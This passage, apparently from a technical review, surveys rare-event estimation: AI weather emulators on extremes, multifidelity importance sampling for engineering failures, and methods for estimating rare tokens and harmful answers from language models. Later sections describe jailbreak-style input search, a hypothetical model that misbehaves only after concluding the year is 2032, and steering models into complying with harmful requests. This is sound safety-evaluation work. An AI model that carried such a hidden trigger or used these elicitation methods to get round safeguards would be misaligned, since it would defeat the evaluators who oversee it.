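This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment. The capped data left out heavy rain, but they also paired the conditions for it with falsely low amounts, so an emulator that could otherwise have extrapolated might have learned the cap.

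A model can also forecast an extreme event poorly even when its training data includes a similar one. In the same study, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm for five storms that each brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The study attributes part of the shortfall to emulators' tendency to smooth out small-scale detail.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI emulators on about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. The emulators mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based model on average weather, but the physics-based model was better on the records at almost every forecast range. The emulators' errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. A lack of training examples of extremes may not be the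 only cause, because these emulators produce a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, which understates extremes.

Newer emulators produce ensembles and avoid some of that averaging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. The best one, FGN, forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But both emulators tested on the 2025 storms tended to underestimate peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble came closer. Both were first trained on ERA5, and further training on more recent ECMWF data did not remove the bias.

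Better training data may help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, an emulator also trained on a global database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size beat those of leading operational models by an average of a day or more, so its four-day forecast was about as good as their three-day one. Its ensembles of up to 1,000 members also captured rare events better than ensembles of 50.

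Researchers can also use a fast model to search for extremes instead of waiting for them to turn up in random runs. In 2022, Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, calculated small changes to the starting conditions that made the simulated storm turn west, much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 before hitting the US East Coast. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. A storm like this is useful for emergency planning, but the search alone doesn't show how likely such a storm is.

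Many approximate runs are therefore useful only if the approximate model contains the mechanism that produces the extreme event. The large ensemble could give a more precise estimate of the odds of a hot day in Shreveport because its emulator could produce such heat. The emulator trained without strong cyclones would not have produced a realistic Category 5 storm, however many times it was run. That emulator was about as accurate on average as the others, and the difference appeared only when Sun and colleagues tested them on real Category 5 storms.

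## Engineering reliability: a cheap model chooses where to run the costly one

Engineers who estimate how often a structure will fail commonly have a slow simulation that they trust and a fast one that they don't. Multifidelity methods combine many runs of the fast model with a few of the slow one, so that the fast model's errors add sampling error but no bias. Peherstorfer and colleagues describe this as giving up some speed for a guarantee that holds even if nobody knows how good the fast model is. The guarantee is relative to the slow model, so if that model misrepresents the real structure, the estimate does too.

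### Correcting a few costly runs with many cheap ones

The simplest method, multifidelity Monte Carlo, uses the cheap model as what statisticians call a control variate. The analyst runs the costly model on n random inputs, and the cheap model on the same n inputs and many others, N in total. The estimate is

(costly average over n) + β × [(cheap average over N) − (cheap average over n)].

The term in square brackets measures how unusual the n inputs were. If the cheap model gives lower results on them than on the full set, they were probably milder than normal, and the correction raises the estimate. The coefficient β scales the correction. The cheap model's two averages have the same expected value, so the correction averages to zero over many repetitions, and the estimate is unbiased however wrong the cheap model is.

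The method works well when the two models' results on the same input are strongly correlated. Let ρ be that correlation. With the best β and approximate runs that take almost no compute, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times that from the faithful runs alone. A correlation of 0.95 cuts the variance to about a tenth.

If cheap runs do cost something, the analyst has to divide the budget. Chaudhuri and Willcox give the variance under the best division as a fraction of what the whole budget would achieve if spent on costly runs. For a single cheap model, the fraction is

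(√(1 − ρ²) + √(cρ²))²,

where c is the cost of a cheap run divided by that of a costly one. With a correlation of 0.95 and cheap runs at a thousandth of the cost, the best division is about 96 cheap runs for each costly one, and the variance falls to 12%.

### Why the correction does little for rare failures

To estimate a failure probability, the analyst labels each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that the correlation that matters is then between the cheap and costly models' labels, and that it can be much lower than the correlation between their outputs.

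Suppose the costly model fails on a share p of inputs, the cheap model on a share q, and both on a share r. The correlation between the labels is

(r − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)).

If failures are rare and the two models share a large fraction of them, pq is negligible next to r, and 1 − p and 1 − q are close to 1. The correlation ρ is then about r/√(pq), so ρ² is about (r/q) × (r/p), which is the cheap model's precision times its recall. Precision is the share of the cheap model's failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that it reproduces.

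A cheap model with precision and recall of 0.5 each therefore has ρ² = 0.25 and cuts the variance by only a quarter. If its runs cost a tenth as much as costly ones, using it gives a variance about 5% higher than spending the whole budget on costly runs. Cutting the variance tenfold would require precision and recall of about 0.95 each.

Two models can fail on different inputs even when their outputs are highly correlated. If the outputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, and each model fails on one input in 100,000, the cheap model fails on only about 47% of the inputs where the costly one fails. Using the cheap model would cut the variance of an estimate of the average output by about 90%, but would cut the variance of an estimate of the failure probability by only about 22%.

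In the earlier example with 10,000 faithful runs and a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a cheap model with a precision and recall of 0.5 would lower the relative error from 3.2 to 2.7. For rare failures, the best β is about equal to the precision, which the analyst can't measure in runs that contain no failures. Even with the right β, neither model would fail on the shared inputs in about 86% of tests, and the estimate would then be half the true rate. In about 4% of tests, the cheap model would raise a false alarm on the shared inputs but no real failure would occur, and the estimate would be negative.

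### Running the costly model where the cheap one fails

The correction leaves the costly runs where they were, spread over inputs that almost never cause a failure. Multifidelity importance sampling, which Benjamin Peherstorfer and three co-authors introduced in 2016, moves them. It has five steps:

1. Draw a very large number of inputs from the real distribution and run the cheap model on all of them.
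2. Keep the inputs on which the cheap model fails.
3. Fit a proposal to those inputs. The usual choice is a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped clusters.
4. Draw new inputs from the proposal and run the costly model on them.
5. Weight each failure of the costly model by the ratio of the input's real density to its density under the proposal, as in any importance sampling, and divide the total by the number of costly runs.

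The cheap model only chooses where to run the costly model, whose results determine what counts as a failure. A false alarm in step 2 wastes some runs of the costly model but does not inflate the estimate.

This can make a mediocre approximate model very useful. Suppose its precision and recall are again 0.5, but the failures it misses lie close to those it finds, so the proposal covers both. If half the draws from the proposal fail and their weights are nearly equal, 1,000 faithful runs give a relative error of about 3%. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, plain counting would need 100 million faithful runs to reach the same relative error.

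Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, tested the method on a six-input mathematical function with a known failure probability of 9.96 in a million. Their approximate model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known results and estimates its own uncertainty. They trained it on 500 evaluations of the true function, used it to make 50 million predictions, and then evaluated the true function at another 500 points drawn from the proposal. Over 30 repetitions, the estimates centred on the true probability. With 1,000 plain runs, the chance of seeing even one failure would have been 1%, and a relative error of 10% would have required about 10 million runs.

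Cole and colleagues then applied the method to a simulation of a rock hitting the hard upper torso of a NASA spacesuit. The suit failed if the contact force exceeded 2,800 pounds. The simulation had four uncertain inputs: the impact speed and three material properties. Each run took 18 hours on ten processor cores. They used 200 runs to train the Gaussian process and 250 to estimate the failure probability. For comparison, they made 2,500 plain runs. The 450 runs gave a narrower confidence interval than the 2,500 and took 81,000 core-hours instead of 450,000.

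The suit's true failure probability is unknown, so this comparison shows a gain in precision but can't show that the estimate is accurate. The failures also weren't extremely rare, since the plain runs included at least one and gave an estimate of at least 1 in 2,500. The results apply to the previous generation of suit, because the computer model of the newer suit NASA was designing was still under development.

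### Failure regions that the cheap model misses

The weights remove bias only if the proposal can produce every real failure. A Gaussian mixture always can in theory, because its density is above zero everywhere, but the density can be so low in some places that no practical number of draws will land there.

Suppose the real failures come from two separate regions of inputs, A and B, each with a probability of 5 in a million, so the true failure probability is 10 in a million. The cheap model reproduces only the failures in A. The analyst fits a proposal distribution that puts half its draws in A and one in a billion in B, then runs the costly model on 1,000 draws from it.

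About 500 of these runs fail, all of them in A. Each has a weight of 0.000005/0.5 = 0.00001, so the estimate is 5 in a million, half the true value. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.7 to 5.3 in a million. The effective sample size, computed from the failing draws alone, is 500, which looks adequate. More runs would narrow the interval around 5 in a million but would not correct the estimate.

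The estimate is still unbiased in the technical sense that its average over all tests is exactly right. In about one such test in a million, a draw lands in B and gets a weight of 0.000005/0.000000001 = 5,000. Divided by 1,000 runs, this adds 5 to the estimate, even though a probability can't exceed 1. That one overestimate offsets the other 999,999 estimates, which are too low by half.

Cole and colleagues found that this problem is common when the training inputs for the Gaussian process are spread evenly. On a function with six separate failure regions, a process trained this way often missed some of them. When they estimated the probability of rarer failures, it often predicted few or none, and the resulting estimate was zero. An estimate of zero looks suspicious, but there is no such warning when the process finds five of the six regions.

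One of their remedies is to count an input as a predicted failure if the upper 95% limit of the prediction crosses the threshold. This usually gave the evenly trained process enough predicted failures to fit a proposal, but the estimates varied widely.

Their main remedy is to choose the training inputs one at a time. If P is the probability of failure that the Gaussian process assigns to an input, the next costly run goes where

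−P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

is largest, which is where P is closest to one half. This happens near the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs, and also in unexplored areas where the process is very uncertain. The training therefore refines known regions and looks for new ones. It produced the accurate results for the six-input function.

The search can still miss failures in a region where the Gaussian process's predictions are wrong but have low estimated uncertainty. In the spacesuit study, Cole and colleagues compared three estimates, and the one from the adaptively trained process was the lowest and had the narrowest interval. They attribute the narrow interval to a higher share of failing runs, but a missed region would lower the estimate and could leave the interval just as narrow. All three intervals overlapped, including the one from plain runs, which is some evidence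 against a large omission.

### Keeping some draws from the original distribution

The partial safeguard mentioned earlier, drawing a fixed share of the runs from the real distribution, is what statisticians call a defensive mixture. If that share is a tenth, the weights can't exceed 10, so the variance is at most about ten times that of plain counting with the same number of runs. The estimate therefore can't be much worse than plain counting with a tenth of the runs.

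In the example with two regions, making a tenth of the draws defensive raises the relative error for region A only from 3.2% to 3.5%. It also prevents the impossible estimate, because a draw from B now has a weight of about 10 instead of 5,000.

But it rarely samples region B. Only 100 of the 1,000 runs come from the real distribution, and each has a 5 in a million chance of landing in B. About one test in 2,000 will include a run that does, and its estimate will be about 1,000 times too high. Nearly all the other tests will still give half the true value. To have a 95% chance of at least one run from the real distribution landing in B, the analyst would need 600,000 runs from that distribution, and so about 6 million runs overall.

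The defensive runs do give an upper limit on the probability of failures that the cheap model missed. If none of the 100 runs fails outside region A, the rule of three puts that probability below 3%. This limit is correct, but it is 6,000 times the probability of region B. Reporting it next to the estimate at least shows that the narrow interval applies only to the known region.

Another safeguard is to build the proposal from several models that take little compute, and Chaudhuri and Willcox describe methods for combining them. This helps if the models miss different failures, but it would not have helped with the New Orleans levees if every simple model had left out the fast retreat of the ice.

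### How much to spend on the cheap model

A better cheap model gives a better proposal and saves costly runs, but improving it uses up part of the budget. Alsup and Peherstorfer (2021), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, work out where to stop. They minimise the total cost,

(costly runs × cost of each) + (cheap runs × cost of each),

for a chosen limit on the mean squared error. The number of costly runs needed is proportional to a measure of the mismatch between the proposal and the distribution it should match. Refining the cheap model reduces that mismatch only down to a floor, because their proposal is a single bell-shaped distribution, which would not fit perfectly even if the cheap model were exact.

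They tested this on heat flow through a rod and the bending of a beam, inferring six unknown material properties from noisy measurements in each case. The fine-grid models used about 256 grid points, and the coarser ones used 8 to 64. The mismatch levelled off quickly as the grid became finer. At moderate accuracy, choosing the right coarser model made the calculation about ten times faster than using the fine-grid model throughout. The coarsest model was too crude, but a very accurate one was unnecessary.

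The speedup was small at high accuracy, because most of the computation went into the runs of the faithful model that produce the final estimate. According to the paper's theory, with the rates of computation and error in these two problems, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many runs of the faithful model but only about five times as much computation on the approximate model.

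These results don't transfer directly to rare failures. Alsup and Peherstorfer limit the absolute error, and their test quantity takes each of its two values about half the time. They also build the proposal to match a whole distribution, whereas a failure probability depends on a tiny part of it. An analyst who chooses the crudest adequate model might save computation on the average case but miss a failure region.

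Cole and colleagues train the Gaussian process on runs of the high-fidelity model, so training and estimation share one budget of runs. They trained on half of the 1,000 evaluations for the six-input function, a fifth for the function with six failure regions, and 200 of the 450 runs for the spacesuit. They fixed these shares in advance but suggest that refining the proposal during training might be more efficient.

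### Severe failures and other open problems

Chaudhuri and Willcox recommend control variates when the faster model is accurate across the whole range of inputs, and importance sampling when a small region of inputs determines the result. Some newer methods combine the two. In others, an algorithm chooses the input and the model before each run by weighing the expected information against the computing time.

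Most of this work estimates the probability of failure without accounting for severity. In the earlier example, where severe harms made up 91% of expected harm, a proposal distribution fitted to all failures in proportion to their frequency would produce about one severe failure for every 1,000 ordinary ones. If 500 of 1,000 runs of the costly model failed, the chance that at least one failure was severe would be only about 40%.

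The analyst can correct this by weighting each predicted failure by its severity when fitting the proposal, so that about 91% of the failing draws are severe. This works only if the approximate model gets severity roughly right. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe similar methods for the average severity of the worst outcomes, but they leave choosing runs adaptively for such measures to future research. They also note that it takes expertise in the field to build approximate models that preserve the information relevant to a particular risk.

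Importance sampling also needs the probability density of every input under the real distribution. Engineers have it because they specify the distribution themselves, and the spacesuit simulation had only four inputs. Nobody has a formula for the density of the queries that users send to a language model. But the model assigns a probability to each answer it generates, so an altered copy of the model can serve as the proposal distribution for answers.

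## Estimating a rare next token in small language models

There is no formula for the distribution of user queries, so Wu and Hilton define their own input distribution. They feed inputs from it to a small language model and estimate how often the model's most likely next token is one particular rare token. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives the example of "tree". The task is artificial, but brute force can find the right answer, so researchers can see how close each method that uses less compute comes to it.

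The models have one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. The eight input distributions include strings of hexadecimal characters, Python fragments that end in a colon, and English words in random order. Each token in an input is drawn independently of the others. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each method to the computation needed for about 2¹⁶ (65,536) passes through the model. In 65,536 ordinary random samples, the most common of these tokens would appear 0.66 times on average, and the rarest would have less than a 0.01% chance of appearing at all.

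### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. Because the positions are independent, an input's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds of each token at each position. The new probability is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(s/T),

where s estimates how much that token, in that position, raises the model's score for the target token, and T controls how far the proposal departs from the original distribution. A low T gives more hits but concentrates them on a few kinds of input, so any other triggering input gets a very large weight.

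ITGIS treats each position separately, so it misses interactions between tokens, such as when the target token is likely only if the last two input tokens are identical. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton adapted the walk from a technique for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

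### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, and doesn't need to find any input that produces the rare token. In these models, the last layer produces 512 numbers that determine the logits, the scores of all possible next tokens.

QLD records these 512 numbers for n random inputs and splits each set into two parts, a and b. Part a is the component along one direction that favours the target token, and part b is everything else. Wu and Hilton choose the split so that the parts are uncorrelated. QLD then pairs every a with every b, which turns n activations into n² candidates. Its estimate is the share of candidates in which the target token has the highest logit. With n = 65,536, there are about 4.3 billion candidates, as many as in the brute-force sample. Sorting the a parts first avoids checking every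 pair, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to n.

The pairing assumes that a and b are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Suppose the target token wins only when a and b are both in their most extreme thousandth. Among 65,536 activations, about 66 have an extreme a and 66 an extreme b. About 4,300 of the 4.3 billion pairs therefore have both, which gives an estimate of one in a million. If the real model produces both extremes together less often than that, QLD overestimates the token's probability.

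In Wu and Hilton's tests, both input-search methods beat QLD. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. QLD beat a baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. That baseline was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Hilton explains that the normal curve fitted the logits except at the extremes.

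Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the group behind the work, still argues for methods like QLD. Its example is SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given string is practically impossible, so an input search would estimate the probability as zero, but treating the output as random gives the right probability immediately. Hilton gives a safety version in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. An evaluator might never write a convincing input from 2032, but could perhaps still find the check for the year inside the model.

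### Splitting one tiny probability into larger ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same methods on the same models and found that input search often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, because it found no input that triggered them. Text is hard to search because tokens can't change gradually, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping one for another.

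Their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), searches among activations, which can change gradually. Multilevel splitting replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. Let s be the margin by which the target's logit exceeds the highest of the others, so that s is negative whenever another token wins. For rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = 0,

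P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from random inputs.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of them exceed.
3. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every copy at random many times, rejecting any move that takes it below the level, so that the copies spread out.
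5. Set a higher level and repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

If one in ten activations survives at each of six levels, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. About 200 of the 2,000 activations survive at each level, so each share has a relative error of about 6.7%. If the copies are effectively independent after their moves, the product has a relative error of about 16%. Plain sampling would need about 37 million runs for the same precision.

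The random moves make the real method take much more compute than this suggests. Parulekar and Liu keep about 40% of the activations at each level, so estimating a one-in-a-million token takes about 15 levels, and they attempt 900 moves for every copy at each level. Each estimate took 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as with input search.

GA-AMLS used more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS. If ITGIS used its full allowance of 65,536 passes, one GA-AMLS estimate took as many operations as more than seven million passes. With that many passes, plain sampling could produce a one-in-100,000 token about 75 times, and the same sample could be used for every other target token. With equal computation, GA-AMLS is therefore worthwhile only for much rarer tokens.

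### Errors from the fitted distribution

The random moves should preserve how common each activation is, which requires a formula for how likely each one is. Parulekar and Liu fit a Student-t distribution to the activations from 65,536 random inputs. This distribution gives extreme values far more probability than a normal distribution does. Draws from the version they chose exceed 5 about once in 490, compared with about once in 3.5 million for a standard normal distribution.

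Under ideal conditions, GA-AMLS gives an unbiased estimate of the token's probability under the fitted distribution. Any mismatch between that distribution and the model's real activations biases the estimate. The fit treats the rescaled coordinates of the activation as independent, so GA-AMLS makes the same kind of assumption as QLD. Both methods may also count activations that no real text would produce.

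The choice of distribution can strongly affect the accuracy of the estimates. Parulekar and Liu tried several on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model. Their default gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low, while a normal distribution gave 11. A Student-t distribution with even heavier tails produced no such underestimates, and neither did one that allowed extremes in different coordinates to occur together. For two other input distributions, the choice made little difference.

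An evaluator without the true probabilities would not know which version to trust. Parulekar and Liu chose their version by testing on tokens with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, which are high enough to check by plain sampling. A distribution that fits well in that range can still be wrong for tokens 10,000 times rarer.

Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal the problem either. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets and measured the errors on a logarithmic scale. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the errors in any setting, so almost all of the error is bias.

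### Scoring an estimate of zero

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. Unlike mean squared error, which rewards an estimate of zero, this score gives it an infinite penalty. To get finite scores, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that evaluators won't have those probabilities in practice, since they are what evaluators are trying to estimate.

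Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, needs no such adjustment. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the cost is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth along the way from p to p̂, with more weight on values near zero. The small constant ε keeps the cost finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes an error of a given ratio cost about the same for a token at one in 100,000 as for one at one in a billion. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With ε close to zero, the costs are:

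| Error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 | 499,000 |

At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive the same penalty, and at α = 2 the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's score. Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. That seems too high. At α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is also the penalty for reporting half the true probability, so an estimator could do well by assigning every rare event a probability of 1.

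### How the ranking depends on the score

The table gives the average cost over the eight input distributions.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

When the score penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. The near tie in the two-layer model comes from the hexadecimal inputs, where some GA-AMLS estimates were far too low. At α = 2, QLD had the best score of all four methods in all 24 combinations. QLD mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens, and this score penalises overestimates lightly. GA-AMLS estimates are closer to the truth on average but vary more, and the worst underestimates dominate its score.

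Input search did far worse than QLD at α = 1.5, with average losses between 225 and 707, whereas Wu and Hilton had found that it did better than QLD. The results differ probably partly because Parulekar and Liu no longer adjusted the zeros using the true probabilities. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

QLD is not a reliable upper limit, though an evaluator who wants to err on the side of caution might prefer it. At α = 2, even giving a one-in-a-billion token a probability of 1 produces a loss of less than 20. QLD's average loss in the two-layer model is 2,017, so some of its estimates there must be severe underestimates.

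None of the methods is accurate by everyday standards. At α = 1.5, a loss of 17 corresponds to being off by a factor of about 110 on every token, and a loss of 67 to a factor of about 1,300. Guessing "one in 10 million" for every token would never be off by more than a factor of 100, so its loss would be at most 16.2, which is lower than every average in the symmetric comparison. The guess works only because Wu and Hilton chose tokens from a known range of probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. Still, it shows that these estimates are far from replacing brute force.

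The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison without tokens that had fewer than 20 or 50 occurrences. Without these tokens, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, particularly in the two-layer model. It still beat QLD in all three models on tokens with 50 to 200 occurrences, which have probabilities of roughly one in 100 million to one in 20 million. For tokens with at least 2,000 occurrences, QLD did better in the two- and four-layer models.

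### From single tokens to harmful answers

The Alignment Research Center points out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. The outputs that matter in practice are long answers or sequences of actions, and many different texts can do the same harm. The inputs were equally unrealistic, since real queries are not strings of independent tokens. QLD and GA-AMLS need only a sample of inputs, not a formula for their probabilities, so an evaluator could in principle apply them to real queries. Nobody knows whether the fitted distributions would remain accurate for real queries, or in models with far more than four layers.

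The experiments also leave out the random sampling of answers. Hilton notes that treating the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input would turn sampled answers into the same formal problem, but none of these experiments tried it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a method related to splitting to full sampled answers. It copies promising half-written answers instead of activations, so it doesn't need a fitted distribution.

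## Sampling from a deliberately less safe copy of the model

Weak versions of a system fail often, and their failures can indicate where a better version will occasionally fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied this idea to two simulated agents, one driving a car around a track and the other keeping a humanoid body upright. After nearly 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too few falls to learn from. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used the training records to teach a neural network which starting conditions tend to end in failure.

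They then tested the finished agent mostly from dangerous starts. Finding one failure took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the typical driving agent, and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. To estimate failure rates, they used importance sampling, weighting each start by the square root of its predicted chance of failure. The simulations were fast enough to establish the true rates with millions of random episodes. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, driving took 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing (about 14 times fewer), and the humanoid took 15,000, compared with 510,000 (34 times fewer).

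Uesato and colleagues concede that their method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. But they used the weak agents only to choose starting points, and ran every test with the finished agent. Angell and colleagues go further with language models. They fix the query and let a less safe copy of the model write at least the beginning of each answer, so the weights have to correct for the copy's choice of words.

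### One query, 10,000 answers

They first gave five safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request once with greedy sampling and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer, % of requests | At least one harmful answer in 10,000, % of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
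| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

The last column counts requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so a request that drew one counts as much as a request that drew 9,000. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being included. Similarly, if the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests to a model that never complied.

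### Recovering the original model's rate

Generating 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often. They make the copy by activation steering, which shifts the model's activations as it generates an answer. This requires no retraining, and the size of the shift is adjustable. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

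The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the true elicitation probability, so a single sample would be enough. Nobody can sample from this proposal without having solved the problem first, but it shows that a good copy must make harmful answers common and raise the probability of all of them by about the same factor.

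These two aims conflict. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the squared relative error of an estimate from N samples:

(1 − r + d) / (rN).

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and d measures how unevenly it amplifies different harmful answers; d is zero if it amplifies them all equally. Suppose a mildly altered copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, with d = 1. With 500 samples, the relative error is about 19%. A strongly altered copy might give harmful answers 90% of the time but have d = 100, because it often gives answers that the original would hardly ever give. Its relative error with the same number of samples would be 47%.

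Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the proposal close to the original. The first is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. The original writes the rest of the answer, and those tokens don't change the weight. Suppose the original model begins its answer by agreeing to help once in 10,000 attempts, and half of those answers are harmful, so the true rate is one in 20,000. If the altered copy agrees half the time, 500 samples contain about 250 such openings, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 125 of them lead to harmful answers when the original takes over, so the estimate is 125 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 20,000. Its relative error is about 8%. Plain sampling would need more than three million answers to match that precision. The technique works best when the opening words decide whether the model complies. If the harm depends on something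 later in the answer, it stays as rare as before.

The second technique is mixing, which sets the proposal's probability for each token to a weighted average of the altered copy's and the original's. If each contributes half, a token can multiply the weight by at most 2, and the limit for a complete answer doubles with every token. It reaches 1,024 after ten tokens and about 10³⁰¹ after 1,000, so mixing gives useful protection only when combined with an early switch. The earlier safeguard of drawing some whole samples from the real distribution is stronger, because with half of the answers from the original model, the weight of a complete answer can't exceed 2.

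This method requires choosing the size of the shift, the share of the original model in the mix and the switching point. Angell and colleagues generate answers to 10% of the queries with many random combinations of these settings. They weight the harmful answers to represent the original model, choose the combination that gives these answers the highest probability, and use it for all queries. In their tests, this combination's estimates had a lower mean squared error than those from any other steering strength they tried.

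### How far plain sampling can check the estimates

Angell and colleagues mainly compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with counts from 10,000 plain samples, and most agreed closely. They report that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

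The gains were similar for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, with 20 questions for each. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer. Mixing reduces computing less than it reduces the number of samples, because it requires running both versions of the model for every token until the switch.

The plain counts are too noisy to be a good standard for rare harms, because if one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 10,000 samples contain only about one harmful answer.

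Angell and colleagues left out queries for which the plain count was zero. This makes the comparison less informative in three ways:

- The remaining counts are too high when harm is rare. At a true rate of one in 100,000, only about one query in ten stays in the comparison, and its plain estimate is at least ten times the true rate.
- The comparison can't reveal cases in which the weighted estimate was high but plain sampling found nothing, which would be the clearest evidence of an overestimate.
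- The safest models get the weakest check. If plain sampling found harmful answers for the same share of queries as in the table above, the comparison covered about 232 of the 313 queries for Llama-3.1-8B but only 56 for Olmo-3-7B.

Some of the published estimates are too low for plain sampling to confirm. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion. Even 10,000 harmless answers would only show that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times higher. At the estimated rate, finding a single harmful answer would take about 200 billion samples on average. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is exactly zero, which can't be right, because at temperature 1 a model gives every possible text some probability.

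Estimates this low may mean that the model is extremely safe on that query. They can also arise when the altered copy writes harmful answers that the original model would almost never give, and the samples miss the harmful answers that the original would give. The sampled answers then have tiny weights, which makes the estimate tiny too.

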